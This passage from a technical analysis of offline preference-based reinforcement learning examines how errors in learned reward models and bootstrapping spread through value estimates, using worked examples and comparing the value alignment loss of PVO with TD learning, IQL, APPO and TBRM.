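An overestimate does not necessarily make the policy worse. In the example with four equally good actions, the policy loses no return, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that raising all values equally preserves the order of the actions. The policy loses return when a worse action gets the higher estimate. Suppose each state offers two actions, one of which earns 0.05 more, and the reward errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy picks the worse action 36 per cent of the time. Over 25 steps, it loses 0.45 of true return on average, and its estimated return exceeds its true return by 1.3.

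When planning is exact, the loss in value also grows at most linearly with $\varepsilon$. The learned reward can overestimate the chosen policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and underestimate the best policy's value by at most the same amount. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best policy's, a bound of 10 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

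Positive errors also spread further than negative ones. As *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains, an overestimated action is more likely to be selected for the next target, while an underestimated action is usually not selected, so its error does not spread. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how an overestimate in one state then raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. According to *Averaged-DQN* (2016), the resulting bias is larger where actions have similar values and in states at the start of long trajectories.

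The standard remedy is double Q-learning, which trains two value functions and uses one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second function has no particular tendency to overestimate the value of the action the first one chose. But in the preference-based pipeline, both functions would learn from the same $\hat r$, so both would tend to overestimate the value of an action with an inflated reward. Double Q-learning would therefore reduce errors from training noise but not the shared reward error.

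Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids an explicit maximum, but its expectile still gives more weight to high estimates. Suppose the data contain many equally good actions in each state, with the same normally distributed reward errors as before. The 0.7 expectile is then 0.034 too high at each step, which adds up to 0.84 over 25 steps. The 0.9 expectile is 2.2 too high over the same 25 steps, not far below the 2.6 from an explicit maximum over four actions.

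Yang and colleagues, in *OPRIDE*, likewise attribute overestimated values to over-optimising the learned reward, and they lower the discount factor where value estimates vary most. Lowering $\gamma$ everywhere from 0.99 to 0.95 would reduce the limit for $\varepsilon=0.05$ from 5 to 1, but would also give later rewards less weight.

A similar problem arises in choosing among whole policies, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the model badly overrates. Ariq and Ahmad tested this by picking the policy with the highest predicted return from random pools. On the walking task, the average shortfall from the pool's actual best policy rose from 0.047 with 8 policies to 0.083 with 32, on a normalised scale. On the running task, where the model ranked policies more accurately, the shortfall fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. Enlarging the pool worsened the result only where prediction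 errors were large compared with the differences between policies.

### Linear value functions and off-policy data

A practical algorithm cannot store a separate value for every state and action, so it uses a function with adjustable parameters. An update for one state then changes the values of others. The effect of reward errors is easiest to calculate for a linear function, $Q_\theta(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of fixed features and $\theta$ is a vector of weights.

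For a fixed policy, write $\phi$ for the features of the current state and action and $\phi'$ for those of the next. TD learning settles, if it settles at all, where the average update over the dataset is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\phi\,(\hat r+\gamma\phi'^\top\theta-\phi^\top\theta)\big]=0.$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives $A\theta=b$, with

$$A=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\phi(\phi-\gamma\phi')^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\phi\,\hat r].$$

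If $A$ has an inverse, the solution is $\theta=A^{-1}b$. The reward appears only in $b$, so replacing the true reward with the learned one changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\phi\,e].$$

The average in this formula can remove part of the reward error. If a thousand recorded steps have identical features, only their average error matters, and independent errors largely cancel. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ can instead amplify the error. When the data follow the policy's own long-run distribution, the typical value error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the typical reward error, as with exact backups, but this bound may not hold when the data come from another policy.

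A two-state example shows how large the effect can be. State $x$ always leads to state $y$, and then the episode ends. All true rewards are zero, so all true values are zero. There is one feature, equal to 1 in $x$ and 1.01 in $y$, so a weight of zero represents the true values exactly. The dataset contains the step from $x$ to $y$ but not the final step from $y$, and the reward model gives the recorded step a reward of 0.05. At $\gamma=0.99$, the TD solution satisfies

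$$\theta=0.05+0.99\times1.01\,\theta=0.05+0.9999\,\theta,$$

which gives $\theta=0.05/0.0001=500$. Exact backups would give $x$ a value of only 0.05. The linear function gives a far worse answer because raising the value of $x$ also raises the value of $y$, which then raises the target for $x$, and no recorded step from $y$ corrects this. If the dataset contains equally many final steps from $y$, with a correct reward of zero, the estimated value of $x$ falls to 0.049.

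The smallest singular value of the matrix measures this danger in general. It is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any vector, and the closer it is to zero, the more the inverse can enlarge an error. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) bounds the error of the linear TD solution by a quantity proportional to $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of a rescaled version of $A$. In the example, $1/\sigma_{\min}$ is 10,000, while $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. The example may not be typical, however. According to the paper, in the settings where earlier theory had shown offline evaluation to be feasible, $1/\sigma_{\min}$ is never much larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$ and is often much smaller. The paper also proves that if the matrix has no inverse, no linear estimator can solve the problem, even with unlimited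 data.

The same inverse can also amplify the error that arises when no linear function can represent the true values exactly. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) proves that, in this case, the largest error of the TD solution is at most $1+(1+\gamma)/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ times the largest error of the best linear fit. A dataset that makes $A$ nearly singular can therefore magnify errors from both a wrong reward and an inadequate value function, and it is hard to tell from the final values which one caused the error. No single matrix describes the behaviour of a neural network, because its features change during training, but it also shares parameters between states.

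### One inflated reward and a stitched path

A reward error can lead to a worse policy even if the backups don't enlarge the error. Tu and colleagues construct an example with six states. An agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The reward model gives the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ a reward of 3 instead of 2. These illustrative rewards satisfy the conditions of their example: 1 for $s_1\to s_3$, 1.5 for $s_3\to s_5$, 1 for $s_2\to s_4$, and 0 for both $s_1\to s_4$ and $s_4\to s_6$.

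| Path | In the data | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$ | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $s_1\to s_4\to s_6$ | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2\to s_4\to s_5$ | yes | 3 | 4 |
| $s_2\to s_4\to s_6$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $s_1\to s_4\to s_5$ | no | 2 | 3 |

The best path from $s_1$ goes through $s_3$ and returns 2.5. Q-learning first gives $s_4$ a value of 3, the higher of its two estimated outcomes, and then passes this value back to $s_1$. Going to $s_4$ appears to be worth 3, so the agent follows the unrecorded path and receives 2. The backup carries the reward error of 1 to the value of $s_1$ without enlarging it, but the error changes the agent's choice there and lowers its return by 0.5.

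The four comparisons in the example cannot reveal the error. People prefer $s_2\to s_4\to s_5$ to both $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$ and $s_1\to s_4\to s_6$. They also prefer $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$ to both paths that end in $s_6$. The inflated reward preserves all four rankings and fits the answers better than the true reward. It raises the predicted probability that people choose $s_2\to s_4\to s_5$ over $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$ from 62 to 82 per cent, so maximum likelihood inflates the reward further if each comparison has only one answer.

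In this example, the outcome with IQL depends on the expectile level. The two steps out of $s_4$ appear equally often in the data, with estimated values of 3 and 0. At level 0.7, the value of $s_4$ is 2.1, so going to $s_3$ still has the higher estimate. At level 0.9, the value of $s_4$ rises to 2.7, and the stitched path has the higher estimate. A higher level makes the algorithm better at joining good parts of different recordings, but also more sensitive to a single inflated reward.

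Tu and colleagues argue that a method that conditions its actions on the returns of recorded trajectories would stay on the path through $s_3$, and they base their own method partly on this idea. For the same reason, such a method would not take a stitched path even if that path really was better.

### Bootstrapping error

Value estimates can also go badly wrong when every reward is correct. TD learning uses one estimate in the target for another, a practice called bootstrapping. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, use the term bootstrapping error for the error that arises when the target includes the estimated value of an action outside the data. IQL's restriction to recorded actions addresses this problem.

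They demonstrated this by training soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed for online learning, on a simulated running robot. The dataset came from an expert policy and included the true rewards. The learned policy's returns were negative, but its $Q$ estimates grew to large positive values, and adding more data did not fix this. They also mapped how errors spread in a small grid world, where the agent had to go from the top left to the bottom left but most of the recorded behaviour went to the bottom right. Standard backups carried large errors from rarely recorded moves into well-recorded parts of the grid.

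The error follows a recursion much like the one for reward error. Let $\zeta_k$ be the error in $Q$ after the $k$-th round of updates, and let $\delta_k$ be the gap between the new estimates and their targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Old errors shrink by the factor $\gamma$ in each round, so values can grow without bound only if the new errors $\delta_k$ keep growing. These errors can keep growing for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces them. A reward error stays fixed unless the reward model is retrained.

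Replacing $\hat r$ with $r^*$ would separate the two causes, because it removes reward error and leaves bootstrapping error. IQL avoids most bootstrapping error but keeps the reward error. The two errors can also interact. Relabelling applies $\hat r$ only to recorded steps, but if $\hat r$ inflates some of their rewards, a neural network may extend the resulting high values to similar, unrecorded actions.

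### Measurements of value error

Bai and colleagues made the most direct measurement in preference-based learning, using Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with 100 preference labels computed from the true reward. During training, they compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted return that the current policy actually earned under the true reward. The estimates were 32 per cent too high for SURF and 25 per cent too high for MRN, two earlier preference-based methods. They were 7 per cent too high for STAR, which limits both the reward model's confidence and the policy's use of poorly supported values.

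This result shows that values can be substantially too high when the reward comes from preferences, but it doesn't identify the cause. The methods differ in several ways, and the experiment was online, so the policy kept collecting new data. Some of the gap could be harmless, because preferences don't determine the overall level of the reward, and a constant offset can raise every value without changing the best policy.

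A more informative experiment would split the total error in the estimate $\hat Q$ into two parts:

$$\hat Q-Q^\pi_{r^*}=\underbrace{\big(\hat Q-Q^\pi_{\hat r}\big)}_{\text{error in learning the values}}+\underbrace{\big(Q^\pi_{\hat r}-Q^\pi_{r^*}\big)}_{\text{effect of reward error}}.$$

In a simulator, researchers could easily run the policy and add up both the learned and the true rewards along the same paths. The difference between the two sums gives the effect of reward error, and the difference between $\hat Q$ and the sum of learned rewards gives the error in learning the values. Repeating this with increasingly inaccurate reward models would show whether TD learning enlarges reward errors beyond their sum. Bai and colleagues report only the total, without separating the two errors.

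Other experiments deliberately make the reward model worse but measure only the policy's performance. *RIME* compared label error rates of 10 and 30 per cent in online learning. As the error rate rose, success on a simulated button-pressing task fell from 93 to 22 per cent without the method's protections against noise, and from nearly 100 to 80 per cent with them. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested offline learning with up to 30 per cent of labels wrong. Its method, which learns from ranked lists of segments, lost less performance than a standard reward model. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30 per cent of labels wrong than the standard model did with none wrong. These results show that label errors harm policies and that better reward learning reduces the harm, but not how much of the harm comes from the value updates.

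The evidence that value errors can harm policies is clearer when the rewards are true. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared estimated and actual values on six Atari games. Standard deep Q-learning consistently overestimated the values, sometimes enormously, and in two games with extreme overestimates, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double Q-learning gave more accurate values and more stable scores. This experiment supports the claim that maximisation can be harmful, but it doesn't measure the effect of a wrong reward because the rewards came from the games themselves.

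### Addition or multiplication

Under exact backups, each reward error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step it travels back, and the value error is the sum of these discounted errors. The value error therefore grows at most linearly with the horizon, rather than exponentially, even when the algorithm maximises over actions.

With a fixed reward error and exact planning, the bound grows more slowly with the horizon than in two better-known results. The bound for imitation learning grows with the square of the horizon. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar dependence for value learning with approximation errors, where the bound on the policy's shortfall contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplied by a coverage coefficient. At $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 9,900, compared with 200 for a fixed reward error. Approximation errors can differ from one round of updates to the next,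 but with a fixed reward error and exact backups, the values converge to the correct values for the learned reward.

Value estimates can grow exponentially when an approximate value function learns from off-policy data. In the two-state example, each update multiplies the current estimate by 0.9999 and adds 0.05, so the estimate slowly approaches 500. If the feature in $y$ is 1.02 instead of 1.01, the multiplier becomes 1.0098. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches nearly 88,000 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing. The reward error starts the growth, but the features and the data determine the multiplier. With the true reward of zero, any nonzero starting estimate would grow at the same rate.

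Kang and Oh's hypothesis is therefore plausible if "amplify" means that errors accumulate over many steps and that the algorithm favours positive ones. IQL can do both, since it passes values back step by step and uses an expectile above the average. IQL could also multiply errors, because it trains a neural network on data from other policies, but only with an unfavourable combination of network and data. Kang and Oh compare algorithms by success rates and episode returns, which do not distinguish between these mechanisms.

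## Value losses defined on whole trajectories

Kang and Oh keep the learned reward model but change how the value function uses it. A TD loss compares the values with $\hat r$ at every recorded step, whereas their value alignment loss compares them only on the difference between two trajectories' totals, which is all that the preference labels measure.

### The reward that a value function implies

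The Bellman equation usually turns rewards into values. Rearranged, it turns values into rewards. For any function $Q$, the induced reward is

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The induced reward is the reward for which $Q$ would be exactly right. Suppose a move leads to a state worth 5, and $\gamma=0.9$, so the discounted value of that state is 4.5. If the move's value under $Q$ is 4.7, the induced reward is $4.7-4.5=0.2$. If its value is 5, the induced reward is 0.5.

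Even a badly trained value function $Q$ has an induced reward, $r_Q$. Kang and Oh prove, for a finite horizon, that always choosing the action with the highest $Q$ is optimal for $r_Q$. A wrong value function is therefore the optimal value function for some other reward. The true optimal value function induces $r^*$, so the gap between $r_Q$ and $r^*$ shows how wrong $Q$ is.

At a recorded step, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ estimates the induced reward using a single next state. Minimising the TD loss therefore fits the induced reward to the learned reward one step at a time.

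### Deriving the value alignment loss

Kang and Oh argue that this step-by-step fit doesn't suit preference data, because the standard bound on $\hat r$ limits only its error in return differences. In their derivation, Kang and Oh start from the quantity that the bound limits, which is the squared gap between the return differences under two rewards. They use the induced reward as one of the two, and the learned reward stands in for the unknown true one. Over $N$ pairs of trajectories, this gives

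$$L_{\mathrm{VA}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(r_Q(\tau^{n,0})-r_Q(\tau^{n,1})-\hat r(\tau^{n,0})+\hat r(\tau^{n,1})\Big)^2,$$

where $r_Q(\tau)$ and $\hat r(\tau)$ are sums over the steps of a trajectory.

The same loss can be written with Bellman errors. The Bellman error at a step is the amount by which $Q$ exceeds the other side of the Bellman equation:

$$b(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]=r_Q(s,a)-\hat r(s,a).$$

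Collecting the terms of each trajectory turns the loss into

$$L_{\mathrm{VA}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{h} b(s_h^{n,0},a_h^{n,0})-\sum_{h} b(s_h^{n,1},a_h^{n,1})\Big)^2.$$

The value alignment loss is the squared difference between the summed Bellman errors of two trajectories. If $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere, every error is zero and so is the loss. But the loss can also be zero when the individual errors are not. For example, if one trajectory has errors of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the other has errors of 0.3, 0 and 0.1, both sums are 0.4. The loss is then 0, although the squared errors of the six steps add up to 0.40.

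When trajectories have equal length, the loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the values. Adding a constant to every value shifts every induced reward equally, and these shifts cancel, as they do when the reward model is fitted. The policy doesn't change either, because every action's value changes by the same amount.

Without a discount, and with deterministic transitions, most of the terms in a trajectory's induced return cancel. If the value after the last step is zero, then

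$$r_Q(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})\big]=V(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_h)\big].$$

The terms in the last sum are the advantages. When both trajectories start in the same state, $V(s_1)$ cancels too, so the loss fits differences in summed advantages to differences in learned return. If one trajectory's return under $\hat r$ is 2 higher than the other's, its advantages should also sum to 2 more.

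### How each loss changes the values

The two losses can move the same value in opposite directions. Let $\delta_l$ be the Bellman error at step $l$ of a segment, estimated from the recorded next state, and let $D$ be the sum of these errors in segment $\tau^0$ minus their sum in segment $\tau^1$. With $V$ held fixed, the gradient of the TD loss over one segment and the gradient of the value alignment loss for one pair are

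$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{TD}}=2\sum_l \delta_l\,\nabla Q(s_l,a_l),\qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{VA}}=2D\Big(\sum_l\nabla Q(s_l^0,a_l^0)-\sum_l\nabla Q(s_l^1,a_l^1)\Big).$$

TD learning corrects each step's value by that step's error, whereas the value alignment loss moves every value in $\tau^0$ by the same amount and every value in $\tau^1$ by the opposite amount. In the following example, the errors sum to 0.6 in one segment and 0.2 in the other, so $D=0.4$. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of each correction when every step has a separate value.

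| Step | Bellman error | TD correction | Value alignment correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau^0$, step 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| $\tau^0$, step 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| $\tau^0$, step 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| $\tau^1$, step 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| $\tau^1$, step 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| $\tau^1$, step 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The value at step 2 of $\tau^0$ is already too low, and the value alignment loss lowers it further. Gradient descent lowers each value in $\tau^0$ by 0.067 and raises each value in $\tau^1$ by 0.067, which makes both sums 0.4 but leaves most of the error at each step.

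A single pair therefore can't show which step has the wrong value, but many overlapping pairs can. Suppose $Q$ is too high for pulling the drawer and correct elsewhere. Then the sum is too high for every segment that contains a pull. The other steps in those segments vary, and they also appear in segments without a pull, where the corrections move their values in the opposite direction. Over many pairs, the value of pulling falls and the other values return to roughly where they were. If two steps always occur together, the loss can't separate their values, just as comparisons of whole segments can't separate their rewards.

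The learned reward affects these corrections only through segment totals. Of the two reward models described earlier, one gives a segment's final step a reward of 1 and the other gives each of its 25 steps 0.04. They produce different TD corrections at every step but identical value alignment corrections for a pair containing that segment. This may not stop reward errors from accumulating, because different segments still share the same values.

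### Preference-based Value Optimization

Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO) is the algorithm that Kang and Oh build on this loss. In its theoretical form, it takes a set of labelled pairs of trajectories and a larger set of unlabelled pairs, both recorded with the same behaviour policy, and works as follows:

1. Fit $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, and fit a transition model $\hat P$ that makes the recorded next states as probable as possible.
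2. Choose the $Q$ that minimises the value alignment loss over the unlabelled pairs, using $\hat P$ to compute the expected value of the next state.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest $Q$.

The second step is an unconstrained minimisation, so standard gradient methods can carry it out. An earlier algorithm by Zhan and colleagues searches for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward and transition models consistent with the data. Kang and Oh consider that search computationally infeasible. PVO avoids it by leaving out pessimism, so its guarantee needs stronger assumptions about coverage.

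The version that Kang and Oh run on simulated robots borrows most of its parts from IQL. It replaces four elements of the theoretical algorithm:

| Element | Theory | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in each pair | Whole trajectories | 25-step segments |
| $V(s)$ | Highest $Q$ over all actions | 0.7 expectile of $Q$ over recorded actions |
| Value of the next state | Average under $\hat P$ | $V$ at the recorded next state |
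| Policy | Action with the highest $Q$ | Advantage-weighted imitation of recorded actions |

$Q$ and $V$ are separate neural networks. $V$ and the policy keep the losses they have in IQL, and only the loss for $Q$ changes:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_{Q,V}(\tau^0)-r_{Q,V}(\tau^1)-\hat r(\tau^0)+\hat r(\tau^1)\big)^2\Big],\qquad r_{Q,V}(\tau)=\sum_{l=1}^{25}\big[Q(s_l,a_l)-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big].$$

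The discount of 0.99 applies to the next value at each step. The 25 learned rewards enter the sum with equal weight.

"Trajectory-level" describes this version only loosely. In the datasets that Kang and Oh generated themselves, an episode lasts 500 steps and a segment covers a twentieth of it. Rewards beyond the end of a segment can influence the values inside it only through $V$. PVO therefore still bootstraps and depends on values from an earlier round of training.

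The reward model lets PVO use far more data than the labels cover, because the fitted $\hat r$ supplies a target for any two segments. A thousand comparisons of 25-step segments include at most 50,000 steps, while the datasets contain between 300,000 and 2.4 million. In the experiments, $\hat r$ is an ensemble of three small networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. PVO has the same settings to tune as IQL, and working with segments doesn't noticeably slow training.

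### The double-sampling problem

PVO's implementation uses the value of one recorded next state where the definition of the induced reward calls for an average over all possible next states. In a random environment, squaring such an estimate introduces a bias, known as the double-sampling problem. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, give its size for a single step. If $\delta$ is the error computed from a sampled next state, then

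$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\delta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\delta]\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(V(s')\big).$$

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which training is meant to reduce. The second comes purely from chance.

Suppose an action gives zero reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, the action's correct value is 4.5. When all values are correct, the Bellman error is zero, but the sampled errors are 4.5 and −4.5, with an average square of 20.25. If training can adjust $V$ to reduce this loss, it will pull the values of the two next states together, even though their true values differ by 10.

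An unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state and action, hence the name. Recordings of a robot rarely contain the same state twice. Kang and Jang describe a standard remedy that trains an auxiliary function to predict $V(s')$ from the state and action, then subtracts $\gamma^2$ times its squared prediction error. In the example, the best prediction is 5, so the remedy subtracts exactly 20.25. The disadvantage is that training becomes a min–max problem, with one function minimising the objective and the other maximising it. The remedy also subtracts too much if the auxiliary function can't represent the true average of $V(s')$.

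Holding $V$ fixed while updating $Q$ makes the variance term of a one-step loss independent of $Q$, so the minimum is still at the correct average, 4.5. This is why IQL can learn from single recorded transitions without an auxiliary function.

Holding $V$ fixed doesn't fully solve the problem for a loss that sums over steps. The randomly selected next state also determines which $Q$ values appear later in the segment, so the noise at one step is correlated with the later terms. If the example continues for one more step, the agent receives 10 in the good state or 0 in the bad one, and the episode ends. With $V$ fixed at its correct values of 10 and 0, a segment through the good state has an induced return of $4.5-9+10=5.5$, and a segment through the bad state has one of $4.5-0+0=4.5$. These differ by 1, but the learned returns differ by 10, so the correct values have a loss of $(10-1)^2=81$.

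The loss reaches zero only if the $Q$ values of the two states differ by 19 instead of 10. If $V$ is then set to the new values and training repeats, the gap approaches 100. If the loss used the expected next value instead of the sampled one, it would subtract 4.5 at the first step of both segments, and the correct values would have zero loss. In a larger dataset, segments that begin in the good or bad state would move the gap back towards 10, because the random transition to that state happens before they start.

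Kang and Oh do not discuss double sampling, but they did test a version of PVO that draws next states from a fitted transition model. These draws are independent of what happens later in the recording, so they remove the correlation. Across four combinations of dataset type and number of labels, the average success rate changed by −2.1 to +2.0 percentage points, and neither version was consistently better. But the simulators behind these tasks are essentially deterministic, so the test doesn't show how well recorded next states would work in a noisy environment.

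### Inverse preference learning and APPO

PVO fits a reward to preferences and then uses that reward to fit $Q$. Inverse preference learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh introduced, skips the reward model and trains $Q$ directly by maximum likelihood. It uses the induced reward $r_Q$ in the preference likelihood, so the predicted probability of choosing $\tau^1$ over $\tau^0$ is $\sigma\big(r_Q(\tau^1)-r_Q(\tau^0)\big)$. IPL therefore has no $\hat r$ whose errors could pass into the values, but it also lacks one to supply targets for unlabelled pairs. Unlike PVO, IPL has a regularisation setting to tune.

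Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), an earlier algorithm by Kang and Oh, keeps the reward model but trains a policy and a value function in alternation. It uses a slightly different induced reward, in which the next state's value is the average over the current policy's actions instead of the highest value:

$$r_Q^\pi(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

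In round $t$, APPO chooses the $Q$ that minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\lambda\sum_{n,h}\big[Q(s_h^n,\pi_t)-Q(s_h^n,a_h^n)\big]+\sum_n\Big|r_Q^{\pi_t}(\tau^{n,0})-r_Q^{\pi_t}(\tau^{n,1})-\hat r(\tau^{n,0})+\hat r(\tau^{n,1})\Big|,$$

where $Q(s,\pi_t)$ is the average value of the policy's own actions in state $s$. The term with $\lambda$ makes APPO pessimistic, because it lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. The other term is the value alignment loss with an absolute value in place of the square. A mismatch of 4 therefore pushes the values no harder than a mismatch of 0.4, whereas under the squared loss it would push ten times as hard.

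The policy update then multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta Q)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If there are only two actions, both equally likely, and their values of $\eta Q$ differ by 0.5, the probability of the one with the higher value rises from 50 to 62 per cent. Repeated rounds shift the policy towards actions with high estimated values.

Kang and Oh also describe a variant, Preference-based Actor-Critic (PAC), that uses the squared loss and returns the average of the policies from all rounds. They prove a guarantee for PAC, but their experiments use the original APPO.

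### One reward for a whole response

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models. It treats the prompt and the text generated so far as the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so transitions are not random and the double-sampling problem does not arise. The reward arrives once, when a program checks whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

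Their method, TBRM, also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with a strength $\beta$. This penalty replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

A language model already computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts these scores into probabilities in exactly this way. TBRM uses the logits as $Q$, so one network provides the values and the policy. The reward at each step becomes $r/\beta+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Summing the Bellman errors over a response makes the intermediate values cancel, as they did for PVO, and leaves

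$$L_{\mathrm{TBRM}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\Big(V_\theta(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}-\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The loss uses only the total reward $r(\tau)$, so it doesn't require dividing the credit for a correct answer among its tokens. Yuan and colleagues point out that small errors at every step are sufficient but not necessary for a good policy, because the policy's shortfall depends on the expected sum of the errors.

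In each round of training, the model answers a batch of problems and takes a gradient step on this loss. The loss doesn't require fresh answers, and the guarantee covers recorded data from other policies, but the experiments were online. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on about 17,400 maths problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With one response per problem, the larger model averaged 42.9 per cent with TBRM and 41.9 with PPO, a standard method that trains a separate value network. With four responses per problem, it averaged 45.4 per cent with TBRM and 44.1 with GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group. These differences are small, but TBRM with one response needed a third less memory than PPO. The experiments used the checker's verdicts instead of a learned reward, so they provide little evidence about the effects of reward model errors.

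Unlike PVO's loss for $Q$, the TBRM loss also adjusts $V$. Yuan and colleagues show why this can matter using a choice between two actions, worth 1 and 0. A version of TBRM that holds $V$ fixed during each round gets stuck at equal values for the two actions, even with unlimited data, while TBRM finds the correct values. PVO would not fail in this example because its loss would compare the two actions directly, and the value of their shared starting state would cancel.

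Yuan and colleagues note that the same cancellation occurs in methods that train language models on pairs of responses, including DPO. They describe such methods as essentially minimising the difference between two trajectories' Bellman errors, which is also the form of the value alignment loss.

### Variance in the TBRM loss

Squaring one sum over a whole response can make training noisy. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002, so a correct answer contributes 500 to the sum and a wrong one contributes 0. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero. The only other term is $V_\theta(s_1)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. If it is 250, the error is −250 for a correct answer and 250 for a wrong one, so each update depends heavily on whether the model's answer was correct.

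Such instability appeared in later tests on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. When a small language model was trained with plain TBRM, the loss oscillated widely with no clear downward trend. A leave-one-out correction made the loss fall steadily. The correction subtracts the average summed error of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's own summed error, which removes any term they share, including $V_\theta(s_1)$. Because this leaves $V_\theta(s_1)$ undetermined, the training objective also kept a small share of the original loss. Normalising the errors in the style of GRPO made the loss look small, but learning stalled.

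With two responses per prompt, the corrected error is one response's summed error minus the other's. The value alignment loss squares this same difference, so the pairing in PVO may reduce variance as well as match the form of the preference data. The effect should be weaker in control tasks, because two randomly chosen segments usually start in different states and have less error in common to cancel.

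The steadier loss on Countdown improved some measures of accuracy but not all. The highest accuracy during training rose from 61 per cent with plain TBRM to 73 per cent with the correction. In testing, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts rose from 74 to 84 per cent after 150 training steps, but the share solved at the first attempt fell from 55 to 46 per cent. After 100 steps, the corresponding figures were 78 and 56 per cent. Plain TBRM solved far more puzzles at the first attempt than supervised training alone, which solved 33 per cent, so it can evidently learn despite the oscillation. Results from one small model on one puzzle are weak evidence that it needs the correction in general.

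## Whether a trajectory-level loss stops errors from accumulating

As part of their hypothesis about Bellman backups, Kang and Oh suggest that their own loss spreads reward errors over a whole trajectory and so reduces their effect on the value estimates. They give no derivation for this or for the rest of the hypothesis. Their experiments vary the number of comparisons and the quality of the recordings, but not the reward error itself.

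With exact backups, reward errors add up at most linearly with the horizon. The hypothesis holds only if the value alignment loss produces different values from the same $\hat r$ and those values rank actions better.

### One solution with zero loss under both

In a task with deterministic transitions, the exact optimal value function for $\hat r$ has zero Bellman error at every step, so its TD loss and its value alignment loss are both zero. It also contains the effect of every mistake in $\hat r$. If the class of value functions is rich enough to include it, training can therefore reproduce all the reward errors under either loss. Kang and Oh write that minimising their loss encourages the values to satisfy the Bellman equation for $\hat r$. Values that satisfy this equation more closely also reproduce the effects of the reward errors more closely.

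The value alignment loss allows more solutions than the TD loss. A TD loss of zero requires a Bellman error of zero at every recorded step, while a value alignment loss of zero, over all pairs of segments, requires only that every segment have the same summed Bellman error. For 10,000 separate segments of 25 steps each, the TD loss imposes 250,000 conditions and the value alignment loss imposes 9,999.

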